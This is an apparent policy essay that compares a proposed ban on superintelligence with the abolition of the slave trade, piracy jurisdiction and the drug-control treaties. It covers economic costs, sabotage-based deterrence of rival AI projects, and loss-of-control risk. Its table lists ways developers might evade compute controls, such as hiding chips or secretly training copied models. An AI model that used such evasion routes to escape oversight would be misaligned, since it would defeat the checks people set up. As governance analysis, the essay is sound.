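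The self-interest in the study belonged to party leaders who wanted to stay in office, while Britain as a whole lost money. Still, the study can easily be read as proof that Britain acted from self-interest, and Lester reads it that way. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons, according to Marginal Revolution's description of their recent paper.

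That support did not extend to paying more for sugar indefinitely. From 1835 to 1846, sugar duties cost consumers at least £5 million a year, a quarter of the slave owners' total compensation. In 1846 Parliament equalized the duties after all. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil grew, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa. The British went on paying for warships to catch slave traders while buying the sugar that kept the trade profitable. A ban on superintelligence might meet similar resistance if it took away tools that people use every day.

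The campaign to ban superintelligence development meets one of Kaufmann and Pape's conditions, since its supporters come from both American parties. It has not yet shown that it has a bloc of voters who would bring down a government over this issue alone. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so a deal between such voters and the government could not work there in the same way.

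### Whether the slave trade was already dying

Kaufmann and Pape's figure is too high if slavery was already losing its value to Britain. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that it was. The slave colonies, in his account, had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution but declined after the American War of Independence. By 1807 they were producing more sugar than they could sell, and he argued that Britain banned the slave trade because it no longer needed it.

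In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher argued that British slavery was near the height of its potential and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Using the same kind of trade statistics as Williams, he showed that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. Kaufmann and Pape report that this trade peaked at 21 percent of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, and that British ships carried just over half of all slaves crossing the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805.

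The decline that Williams described came mostly after abolition, and abolition helped cause it. Deaths outnumbered births among slaves in most Caribbean colonies, so planters depended on new captives. Davis notes that between 1807 and 1834 the slave population fell by 25 percent in Britain's new sugar colonies and by 11 percent in Jamaica. He concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's case but had not explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were failing. The troubles of older colonies such as Barbados may have shaped that impression.

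Williams's claim that Britain had earlier benefited from slavery has held up better. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth estimate that wealth from slavery raised British income by about as much as ten years of economic growth. Because this estimate covers earlier gains, it doesn't measure what Britain gave up after 1807.

Wright (2020) defends a different part of Williams's argument, that by the nineteenth century industry could have managed without slaves. His main evidence is the price of American cotton, which returned to its prewar level after two decades of war, abolition and reconstruction. Free farmers could grow cotton on small plots. Sugar was harder to produce without slaves, because it needed costly mills and few free workers would accept the conditions on the plantations.

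The evidence supports Drescher's view that abolition was a sacrifice, though not necessarily of the full 1.78 percent. Every version of the calculation uses national income, which measures only what British people lost and leaves out what freedom was worth to the enslaved.

### The same share of today's economy

The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year, China's $20 trillion and the world's $120 trillion. A sacrifice on Britain's scale, 1.78 percent of output, would come to about $570 billion a year for the United States, $360 billion for China and $2.1 trillion for the world.

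The leading AI companies still earn much less than that. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If both reports are right, their combined revenue is about a quarter of the American figure, or 0.4 percent of American output. By comparison, West Indian sugar was worth about 4 percent of British national income in 1805–06.

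Revenue is a rough measure of what a ban would cost. Users often gain more from a product than they pay for it, so revenue can understate the cost. It can also overstate the cost, because the companies spend much of it on chips, electricity and staff that other industries could use. The companies are also growing so fast that any comparison based on this year's sales will soon be out of date.

Capital spending is larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, mostly on data centers and equipment. This equals 2.3 percent of American output, more than the share Britain gave up. But if the companies did not build data centers, they could invest the money elsewhere and would lose only the difference in returns. If AI investments earned 15 percent a year and the next best use earned 10 percent, forgoing one year's spending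 would cost about $36 billion a year.

Investors who have already paid for data centers are in a different position, much like the owners of slaves in 1833. Britain paid compensation equal to five percent of its output, which for the United States today would be $1.6 trillion. The four companies' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 totals about $1.1 trillion, so a payment on the British scale would cover all of it. The companies would lose less than they spent, because they could still use the data centers for permitted work.

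Most British abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person. Parliament paid partly because its wealthy members feared setting a precedent against private property. Marginal Revolution argues that paying was the only practical and peaceful way to free the slaves. Compensating AI companies could also weaken their resistance to a ban, but it would reward them for building so much before governments acted. A promise of full repayment might even encourage them to build more.

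### What a ban would take away

The cost of a ban depends mostly on which AI systems it covers. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so companies would keep most of their current revenue and could go on finding new uses for those models. They would lose the growth they expected from selling better ones.

The draft's compute threshold would also forbid many better but still limited systems, and losing these would be a larger loss. Published estimates of what such systems could add to the economy differ about tenfold. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably automate about 5 percent of work tasks within ten years and save about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI, the kind that produces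 text and images, could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years.

To compare these estimates with Britain's sixty-year average, suppose the gains build up evenly for ten years and then stay level for fifty. The average yearly gain is then

(10 × ½ + 50) / 60 ≈ 0.92

times the final one. Acemoglu's estimate gives an average of about 0.6 percent of output, a third of what Britain gave up, and Goldman Sachs's gives about 6.4 percent, well over three times as much. Both estimates are older than the AI agents now in use and may be too low. But some of the gains would come from existing models, which a ban could leave in place.

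The possible gains from superintelligence are far larger than what Britain paid. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy examined whether AI that can do all human work could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year. Growth could speed up because more output would pay for more AI workers, who would then produce still more output and research. Skeptics reply that experiments, construction and legal approval take time however intelligent the workers are.

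| What a ban gives up | Assumption | Possible loss, as a share of the output the world would otherwise have |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI products | Existing models stay in use | Close to zero |
| Better but limited systems | Acemoglu's estimate | 0.6 percent a year, averaged over sixty years |
| Better but limited systems | Goldman Sachs's estimate | 6.4 percent a year, averaged over sixty years |
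| Superintelligence | Growth of 30 percent a year instead of 3 | 26 percent after one year, over 900 percent after ten |

If growth of 30 percent is possible, the loss in the first year alone would be about fifteen times the British share. The British precedent therefore supports a ban that would deny the world some improvements to limited systems. It can't show that governments would give up gains as large as some people expect from superintelligence, because no country has been asked to.

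### Forecasts, rivals and danger

Britain gave up income that its merchants and planters already had. Nobody yet earns anything from superintelligence, so a ban would not reduce any household's current income. Voters may find it easier to give up predicted income than income they already have. Investors may not, because share prices already include some of the hoped-for profits.

Britain also acted alone, and its rivals took much of the business it gave up. It could accept this because the biggest gainers, Brazil and the Spanish colony of Cuba, could not threaten British power. Kaufmann and Pape found little evidence that British leaders worried about falling behind them. The campaign carried some military risk, as searches of merchant ships led to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and a long quarrel with France. But Britain had by far the strongest navy, and no rival could have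 gained a weapon from the slave trade that would have changed that.

AI might offer such a weapon. If superintelligence could design new arms or break into an enemy's computers, a government that gave it up alone might lose its independence, not just 2 percent of its income. The United States and China would each have to consider this risk, which figures for economic output don't include.

A shared halt would largely remove the fear of falling behind, as long as each country could check that the other had stopped. It would also reduce each country's economic loss, because no rival could take over the abandoned market. But Kaufmann and Pape warn that cooperation can make governments less willing to pay, since each starts to ask whether it is paying more than its share. Americans could fairly ask this, because their companies lead the industry and would give up more. Britain's isolation made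 it more willing to pay, as continuing the campaign became a matter of national pride.

British taxpayers also paid mainly to benefit foreigners, whereas a ban on superintelligence would mostly protect the countries that adopted it. Governments routinely spend more on protecting their own people. The United States, for example, spends about 3 percent of its output on defense.

The forecast gains should also count for less if people might lose control of the system meant to produce them. But the gains remain large even when reduced in proportion to that risk. If superintelligence had only a 5 percent chance of staying under control and producing growth of 30 percent a year, the expected gain after ten years would be almost half of the output the world would otherwise have. The stronger argument is that losing control could also destroy what people already have, including their lives.

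Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compared these gains and losses in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Dividing the growth rate by the risk gives ten, so going ahead is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones starts with a ratio of six, which rises as people get richer because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra money.

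The result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If doubling people's income halves the value of another dollar, society should continue with AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If doubling their income cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent.

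The possible gains include lives saved as well as money. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives.

A temporary halt would only postpone these benefits. Suppose people care equally about each of the next hundred years, and superintelligence would bring the same benefit every year if it stayed under control. A five-year halt would then lose 5 percent of the benefits. If the risk of catastrophe without a halt were 10 percent, the halt would be worthwhile if it cut that risk to about 5 percent. A smaller cut would be enough if the calculation also included the lives and income people already have. A permanent ban would give up the benefits in all hundred years, so under these assumptions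 it makes sense only if people expect superintelligence to remain too dangerous throughout.

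## Piracy law and jurisdiction over those who defy a ban

People who break a country's ban on superintelligence development may be abroad. A state can normally prosecute a crime only if it has some link to it. The crime may have happened on the state's territory or on a ship flying its flag, one of its citizens may have committed or suffered it, or it may have harmed the state's security. Piracy is the oldest exception. Any state may seize pirates on the high seas and try them, even if the pirates, their ship and their victims are all foreign. Lawyers call this universal jurisdiction. A similar rule for superintelligence would let any country prosecute the people building it.

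### Enemies of all mankind

Jurists traditionally called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, Latin for "enemy of all mankind". The legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich, in *The Piracy Analogy* (2004), argues that the phrase only labels the rule without explaining it. It originally described sea raiders organized enough to make war on all their neighbors, and jurists later applied it to ordinary robbers. Few pirates attacked everyone. In 1885 an American court heard the case of the *Ambrose Light*, a ship belonging to Colombian rebels who fought only their own government. The judge rejected the argument that a crew with a single enemy could not be pirates, although he released the ship on other grounds.

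States have seldom used universal jurisdiction to try pirates. Kontorovich cites a history of piracy law that found fewer than five reported cases in three hundred years. The true number is higher, because navies hanged some pirates at sea and many remote courts published no reports. States have little incentive to try pirates who attacked other countries' ships, because they would pay for trials that mainly benefit others, and universal jurisdiction permits these trials without requiring them.

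The current law of piracy is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Article 101, as quoted in the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, defines piracy as an illegal act of violence, detention or robbery that the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft commit for private ends. The attack must be on another ship or aircraft on the high seas, or on a target in some other place outside every state's jurisdiction. Under Article 105, any state may seize the pirate ship, arrest the people aboard and try them in its own courts. Only warships, military aircraft and marked government ships may seize the ship, according to IAPH, an international association of ports.

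This definition leaves out much violence at sea. In 1985 Palestinian gunmen traveling as passengers seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* and killed an American. The piracy rule probably did not cover them, because they claimed a political cause and had not attacked from a second ship, so governments wrote a separate convention in 1988. An attack in a country's coastal waters counts as armed robbery rather than piracy, and is mainly that country's responsibility. In 2008, foreign navies needed the UN Security Council's permission and the Somali government's consent to chase pirates into Somali waters. The Institut de Droit International (2023) considered whether the definition was too narrow and noted that widening it would mean amending the convention that contains it.

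An illicit AI project would meet almost none of the conditions for piracy. Its data center would probably be on some country's territory, and even if the chips were on a ship, training a model is not an attack on another vessel. A company might be acting for private ends, as piracy requires, but a state project would not.

### Heinous crimes and unprotected criminals

Governments could still copy the principle that any state may try an offender, without copying the definition of piracy. Since the Second World War, courts have extended this universal jurisdiction to war crimes, genocide and torture, often by comparing them to piracy. Israel's courts made this comparison when they tried Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust. The argument is that any state could try pirates because their crime was so evil, so any state may also try people who commit worse crimes.

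Kontorovich thinks the comparison fails. European governments licensed privateers to commit the same robberies, which they would hardly have done if they had considered sea robbery uniquely evil. Jurists thought massacring civilians was much worse than piracy, yet the law did not let uninvolved states punish such massacres. He suggests that pirates were treated differently because they acted without any government's permission, so their home countries were unlikely to object when another country hanged them. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Piracy and International Law* makes the same point and contrasts pirates with the officials and soldiers accused of modern human rights crimes.

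If this explanation is right, the analogy between pirates and frontier AI developers is weak, because powerful governments back the developers and regard their success as a national goal. If a Chinese court tried American engineers for work done in California, or an American court tried Alibaba's staff for work done in Hangzhou, the other government would almost certainly retaliate.

Kontorovich is not fully satisfied with his own explanation, because the victims' governments might have wanted to try the pirates themselves. Opinio Juris' *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) mentions another possibility, that the rule served the practical need to police the sea.

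The best reply to Kontorovich is that states can create new jurisdiction by agreement, whatever the purpose of the old piracy rule. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require their members to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and to try them or hand them over, regardless of nationality. Kontorovich grants that his history doesn't show that wider universal jurisdiction is undesirable. He adds that if pirates had really threatened all mankind, any state could have tried them under the ordinary rules for attacking its own interests. Supporters of a ban believe that superintelligence really would threaten every state, so they don't need the comparison with piracy.

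But a state could use the same reasoning to claim jurisdiction over almost any foreign case it found alarming. Kontorovich warns that jurisdiction based on diffuse harm has no clear limit. The claim would also be least convincing to the governments most likely to shelter a project, since they would not believe in the danger.

Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court prosecutes such crimes, but neither the United States nor China has joined it. The existing crime also requires an attack on civilians, so a training run that harmed nobody would not qualify.

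### Searching foreign slave ships

The slave trade shows that condemning a practice as immoral does little to create jurisdiction over it. In 1816 a British ship captured the French slaver *Le Louis* off West Africa. A British judge, Sir William Scott, ordered its return the following year. He ruled that no country could search another's ships in peacetime without permission, even to stop a trade he thought unjust.

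Britain therefore had to negotiate for a right of search with one government after another. Its treaties of 1817 and 1818 with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands also set up mixed courts, the busiest of them at Freetown in Sierra Leone. Each treaty partner appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to decide which arbitrator would join them. The courts could condemn a ship and free the captives, but the crew's own country had to punish the crew. Martinez counts more than 600 cases and almost 80,000 people freed.

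Governments also tried calling the slave trade piracy. A US law of 1820 did so and carried the death penalty, but it applied only to Americans and people serving on American ships. The only slave trader executed under it was Nathaniel Gordon, in 1862. Kontorovich considers the treaties good evidence that there was no universal jurisdiction over slave trading, since Britain would not have needed them if there had been. He thinks governments that called slave trading piracy in their treaties were using the word loosely.

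In an 1826 treaty, Brazil promised Britain that slave trading by Brazilians would soon count as piracy. Britain's right to search Brazilian ships expired in March 1845, and Brazil refused to renew it. That August, the British Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let British courts condemn Brazilian slave ships without a Brazilian judge. British ministers argued that the treaty's loosely worded piracy clause was still in force and gave them all the authority they needed. Brazil protested that the act violated its sovereignty, but British warships later seized slave ships in its harbors. Parliament did not repeal the act until 1869, long after the trade had ended.

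An AI treaty could use a mixed court to decide whether a cluster of chips was illegal and order its surrender, while leaving each country to try its own engineers. Settling disagreements by lot would prevent deadlock, whereas the MIRI draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. But a government would have to be very confident of its own compliance to accept a decision made by chance.

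### Extradite or prosecute

The hijacking convention of 1970 is a better model for pursuing individuals. If a hijacker lands in a member country that has no link to the flight, that country must extradite the hijacker or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The prosecutors don't have to win, but they must treat the case like any other serious crime. The rule binds only members, and unlike universal jurisdiction, it imposes a duty.

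Jurisdiction like that over pirates would be appropriate for AI companies because their work easily crosses borders. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft would make each of the three governments responsible for stopping its part, and would also forbid funding, hosting or teaching prohibited research. A duty to extradite or prosecute would also cover the employee if they fled to a fourth country. Companies can't be extradited, but governments could fine them and confiscate their chips wherever they had any.

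Each country would first have to make the same conduct a crime, since courts commonly refuse extradition for acts that are legal at home. Definitions based on compute help because judges in different countries can apply a number more consistently than a phrase such as "superhuman performance". The treaty would also need an exception for informers. The MIRI draft provides asylum for people who expose a secret project, some of whom would have worked on it.

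The model is weak because a government can offer to prosecute its own agents. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States accused two Libyans, one of them an intelligence officer. Libya refused to surrender them, citing a related treaty on aircraft sabotage that let it try them at home. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992, and Libya handed the men over in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands. The sanctions took seven years to work against a fairly weak country, far longer than a large training run lasts.

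### Countries that stay outside a ban

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it ordered them all to pass laws banning private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on superintelligence would oblige all governments to act against companies, but any one of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could veto it.

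Scher and colleagues would begin by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would have to approve and track sales of the less specialized chips covered by the draft. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, though members could withdraw that too. Countries that joined would get chips and help with security. These measures could work well on countries that import all their chips, but they would have much less effect on China if it stayed out, since China is building its own supply chain.

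If a country outside the treaty went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. If those steps failed, or in an emergency, the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", which include seizing chips, bombing AI hardware and carrying out sabotage by hacking. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, avoid civilian harm where practical and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action.

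Members could use the same measures against one another. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack after leaving. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These powers are broader than they look because one of the draft's definitions presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that trained another model the size of DeepSeek-R1, perhaps for its hospitals, would fall under that presumption. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should protect that country, but the attacking country would first decide for itself whether the requirement was met, and the council would review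 that decision later.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers will threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed. A government that sees a rival close to superintelligence will try to disable the project, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. A rival that expects this has less reason to start.

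They also doubt that anyone could protect a project against such attacks. Missiles can reach any data center above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies or hackers could still get in. One of the three, Alexandr Wang, now runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

The table compares their ladder of escalation with the one in the MIRI draft.

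| Step | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Deny them to countries outside the treaty | Deny them to terrorists and small pariah states |
| Pressure | Sanctions, visa bans, appeal to the Security Council | Demands for inspection, backed by the threat of sabotage |
| Secret action | Intelligence gathering and hacking | Spying, then tampering with training runs or chips |
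| Open action short of bombing | Seizure of chips | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Military force | Strikes limited to AI hardware and facilities | Strikes on data centers or power plants, then wider hostilities |

Scher and colleagues want force to support a ban that may last for decades, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff that gives countries time to develop inspections and eventually build more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because, without verification or the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of cheating and continue development.

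Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger. A government that detects incoming missiles knows it is under attack, but it may not know whether a rival's training run will produce superintelligence or a better chatbot. Training runs also often fail on their own, so a rival may not notice successful sabotage, in which case it can't be deterred by it. If the rival does notice, it may hide its next project or spread it over more sites. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing not to fortify data centers, much as the superpowers limited missile defenses in a 1972 treaty, from which the United States withdrew thirty years later.

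Sabotage usually delays a program instead of ending it. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded its program, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

### The UN Charter and nuclear powers

The UN Charter forbids countries to threaten or use force against one another. The two main exceptions are force that the Security Council authorizes and self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on self-defense and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require striking first. But a training run isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and although many lawyers accept a first strike against an imminent attack, far fewer accept one against a danger that may develop later.

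After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Members of an AI treaty could promise not to complain about such strikes, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had never joined. The UN Charter also overrides conflicting treaties. Hacking is harder to classify because lawyers disagree about how much damage it must do before it counts as force.

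The rule against striking early also protects countries from other governments' mistakes. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that officials had linked to nerve gas, and the United States never published convincing proof. Governments could make the same mistake with data centers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 suspected sites hide forbidden training, and analysts correctly identify 18 of them but also wrongly accuse 5 percent of the rest, or 49 innocent sites. Almost three in four strikes on the accused sites would then hit an innocent one. Inspections could correct many of these errors, but a country outside the treaty would have no duty to admit inspectors.

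Countries have mostly used such force against weaker opponents. Kontorovich notes that powerful states usually claimed universal jurisdiction over the citizens of weak ones, which could not effectively object. Britain seized slavers in Brazilian harbors but waited for American consent before it routinely searched American ships. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear facilities. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

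An attack on an American, Chinese or Russian data center could start a nuclear war. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* accepts even war as a possible consequence, because saving humanity would justify it. Whether a strike is worth the risk depends on how much it lowers the chance of human extinction. Suppose it would lower that chance by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of nuclear war by 5. The strike would be worthwhile only if extinction were more than two and a half times as bad as the war. Many people would agree that it is, because extinction would also prevent all future generations. But if the target country could rebuild within a year, the strike might lower the chance of extinction by much less than 2 points, while the risk of war would be just as high.

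## Drug scheduling and licensed exceptions

Hospitals use morphine, although making or selling it without permission is a crime almost everywhere. A ban on superintelligence would similarly have to allow medical and scientific AI. The drug treaties have combined prohibition with licensed supply for more than sixty years, and their record shows what such a system can control and where it tends to fail.

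### Schedules and yearly estimates

The United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* requires members to limit drugs "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes". It sorts them into four lists, called schedules. Schedule I, which includes morphine, carries the full set of controls. Schedule II drops some of the rules for pharmacies, and Schedule III covers weak preparations that people are unlikely to abuse. Schedule IV lists the Schedule I drugs that are most dangerous and have little medical value, such as heroin. A government may ban these even as medicines and allow them only for research.

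Any member, or the World Health Organization (WHO), can propose adding a drug to the lists. The WHO judges whether people are likely to abuse the drug much as they abuse a listed one, with similar harm, or could convert it into a listed drug. A commission of governments then votes on the proposal. The commission can also impose temporary controls while the WHO is studying the drug.

Each year, every government estimates how much of each drug it will need. The estimates go to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of thirteen independent experts. A country's manufacture *M* and imports *I* must then satisfy

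*M* + *I* ≤ *C* + *U* + *X* + *S*,

where *C* is the amount consumed in medicine and science, *U* the amount turned into other products, *X* exports and *S* additions to stocks. Apart from exports, each amount on the right counts only up to the government's estimate. Suppose a country estimates that it will consume 100 kilograms of morphine, imports 110 and still has the extra 10 at the end of the year. The Board subtracts 10 kilograms from the next year's allowance.

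A government can raise its estimate during the year if it explains why. If a government files no estimate, the Board sets one for it. In 2024 the Board approved more than 3,800 estimates and set 380 itself, according to IDPC's *The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) report for 2024* (2025).

### A shipment of morphine

Suppose a British company makes morphine from Indian opium for a hospital in Uganda. The convention requires a check at each step:

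1. An Indian government agency chooses the plots and licenses each farmer to grow poppies on a stated area. The farmer must hand over the whole crop, and the agency must collect it within four months of the harvest.
2. Britain issues an import certificate for the opium, and India then issues an export authorization. A copy travels with the cargo. British officials send the authorization back to India with the amount that arrived, so any shortfall is visible to both governments.
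3. The British company needs a license for its business and its factory, plus regular permits stating which drugs it may make and how much. It may not build up more stock than it normally needs.
4. Uganda and Britain repeat the exchange of certificates for the finished morphine. Britain also checks that the shipment fits within Uganda's estimate.
5. The hospital supplies morphine to patients on prescription and records every purchase and use. It must keep the records for at least two years.

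Governments also send the Board their trade figures every quarter, so it can compare what Britain says it exported with what Uganda says it received.

A 1988 convention added controls on precursors, the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs. Most have lawful uses, so governments monitor the trade instead of banning it. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting country can notify the importing country online, and the importing country can object if the buyer looks suspicious. Mishra (2026) reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that more than 190 countries and territories used this system in 2025, for over 34,000 planned shipments. That March, it stopped three tons of a chemical used to make fentanyl, enough to make 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses.

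In 2017 governments put the two main fentanyl precursors under international control. Traffickers switched to other chemicals, so governments had to add more in 2022 and 2024, including one found in a shipment they stopped.

### Diversion, shortages and delayed research

According to Mishra, the Board describes diversion, the movement of lawful drugs into illegal markets, as "very low". The Board is judging a system it helps to run, but the claim is plausible for international trade, where two governments check each shipment. Larger diversions have happened within countries. From 2006 to 2012, American companies supplied about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received almost nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

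The companies had licenses, and most of the pills went to people with prescriptions. The American government had also raised the limit on oxycodone production more than fivefold between 2002 and 2013. Officials relied heavily on past sales and prescriptions to estimate medical need, so overprescribing inflated their estimates.

The same way of estimating need can understate it in poor countries. In 2017 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* found that the world distributed about 299 tonnes of opioid painkillers a year, measured as morphine, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. The commission estimated that supplying enough morphine to everyone who lacked it would cost only about $145 million a year at the lowest available prices, so price can't be the main obstacle.

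INCB (2026) reports that consumption is still concentrated in North America and Europe, although there is enough raw material, and suggests that some governments underestimate their needs. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) calls the shortage a longstanding failure of the drug control regime itself. Both explanations can be right. Governments can raise their estimates, so the treaty's ceiling alone does not keep morphine from patients. But if doctors prescribe little because they lack training or fear prosecution, a health ministry that bases its estimate on past use will conclude that the country needs little.

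Strict schedules have also slowed research. From 1968 to 2021, the University of Mississippi was the only institution that could lawfully grow cannabis for American researchers. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, scientists published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD and similar drugs, covering about 40,000 patients. After governments banned the drugs, such studies almost stopped for decades. The bans were only part of the cause, since LSD's main manufacturer had already stopped supplying it in 1965. The treaties allow research on even the most tightly controlled drugs, but scientists need licenses, secure storage and a lawful supplier.

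### Drugs designed to escape the lists

A chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule to make a drug that is not on any list. By the end of 2023, countries had reported more than 1,200 of these new psychoactive substances to the United Nations. A laboratory can produce a new one in weeks, but listing it internationally usually takes a year or more.

Some governments therefore ban whole chemical families. China did this with fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, and its exporters then shifted towards selling the ingredients to traffickers in Mexico. Users have also moved to other families. Drink and Drugs News' *Global opioid market at a ‘turning point’, says UNODC* reports that the change from opium products to synthetic opioids (fentanyls, nitazenes and orphines) could be permanent.

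Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost any substance that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. It exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. More than 300 shops stopped selling the banned substances, but street dealers took over part of the trade. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because it could count as an exempt medicine. An appeal court later rejected that defense, and in 2023 Britain listed nitrous oxide by name. In 2026 a delegate to the UN drugs commission from a country that bans drugs both by family and by effect said scheduling was "still a challenge", according to CND Blog (2026).

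### What an AI schedule would list

An AI treaty could schedule models, training runs, chips or methods. The MIRI draft controls all four.

| Item | Drug equivalent | Treatment in the MIRI draft | How someone might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Finished drugs | Existing models stay in use, but large changes to them are forbidden | Copy the model and train it further in secret |
| Training runs | Manufacture | Free below 10²² FLOP, allowed with approval up to 10²⁴, forbidden above that without an exception | Use better methods in a smaller run |
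| Chips | Precursors and equipment | Registration of large clusters and approval of transfers | Hide chips or combine small clusters |
| Methods | Recipes | Only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP | Do research in secret |

Listing dangerous models one by one would work badly, because officials can identify a dangerous model only after it has been trained. The draft instead lists approved methods and forbids all others in larger training runs, just as ordinary medicines law forbids the sale of new drugs until they are approved. This avoids the problem of new psychoactive substances, which can escape drug schedules because they aren't yet listed.

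Besides allowing small runs, Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling. The director-general of the treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety tests and other activities judged safe. An exemption could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or make approval the default for smaller ones.

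For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to submit all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the data center, so either country could stop a hospital project in India, for example. The drug treaties leave more power with each government. If the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) disagrees with a government's estimate of its drug needs, it can publish its own estimate, but it needs the government's consent to amend the original.

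Governments would be tempted to use a veto over other countries' research to protect their own companies. The draft also has one technical body both judge the danger and run the licensing, whereas in the drug system the WHO does the medical assessment. A separate scientific panel that published its reasons would make unfair refusals easier to challenge.

Even honest officials may refuse too many applications, because they would expect blame for approving a dangerous system, while few people would notice if a refusal prevented the discovery of a medicine. Publishing waiting times and refusal rates would at least reveal some of that harm.

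The draft also lets its council limit world production of AI chips, with room to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The council would then need to estimate demand. If it based its estimates on past use, countries with little AI today would get few chips, much as countries that prescribe little morphine report little need for it.

### A protein model above the limit

Leahy and Alfour cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of the scientific value of AI. AlphaFold 2 took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so a similar run would need no approval under the draft. But in 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, which can design new proteins, on data from 2.78 billion proteins. The largest version took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7 percent above the draft's limit.

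A research institute that wanted to repeat that run under the treaty could make it slightly smaller and apply for ordinary approval, probably with little loss of quality. A model ten times larger would need an exception.

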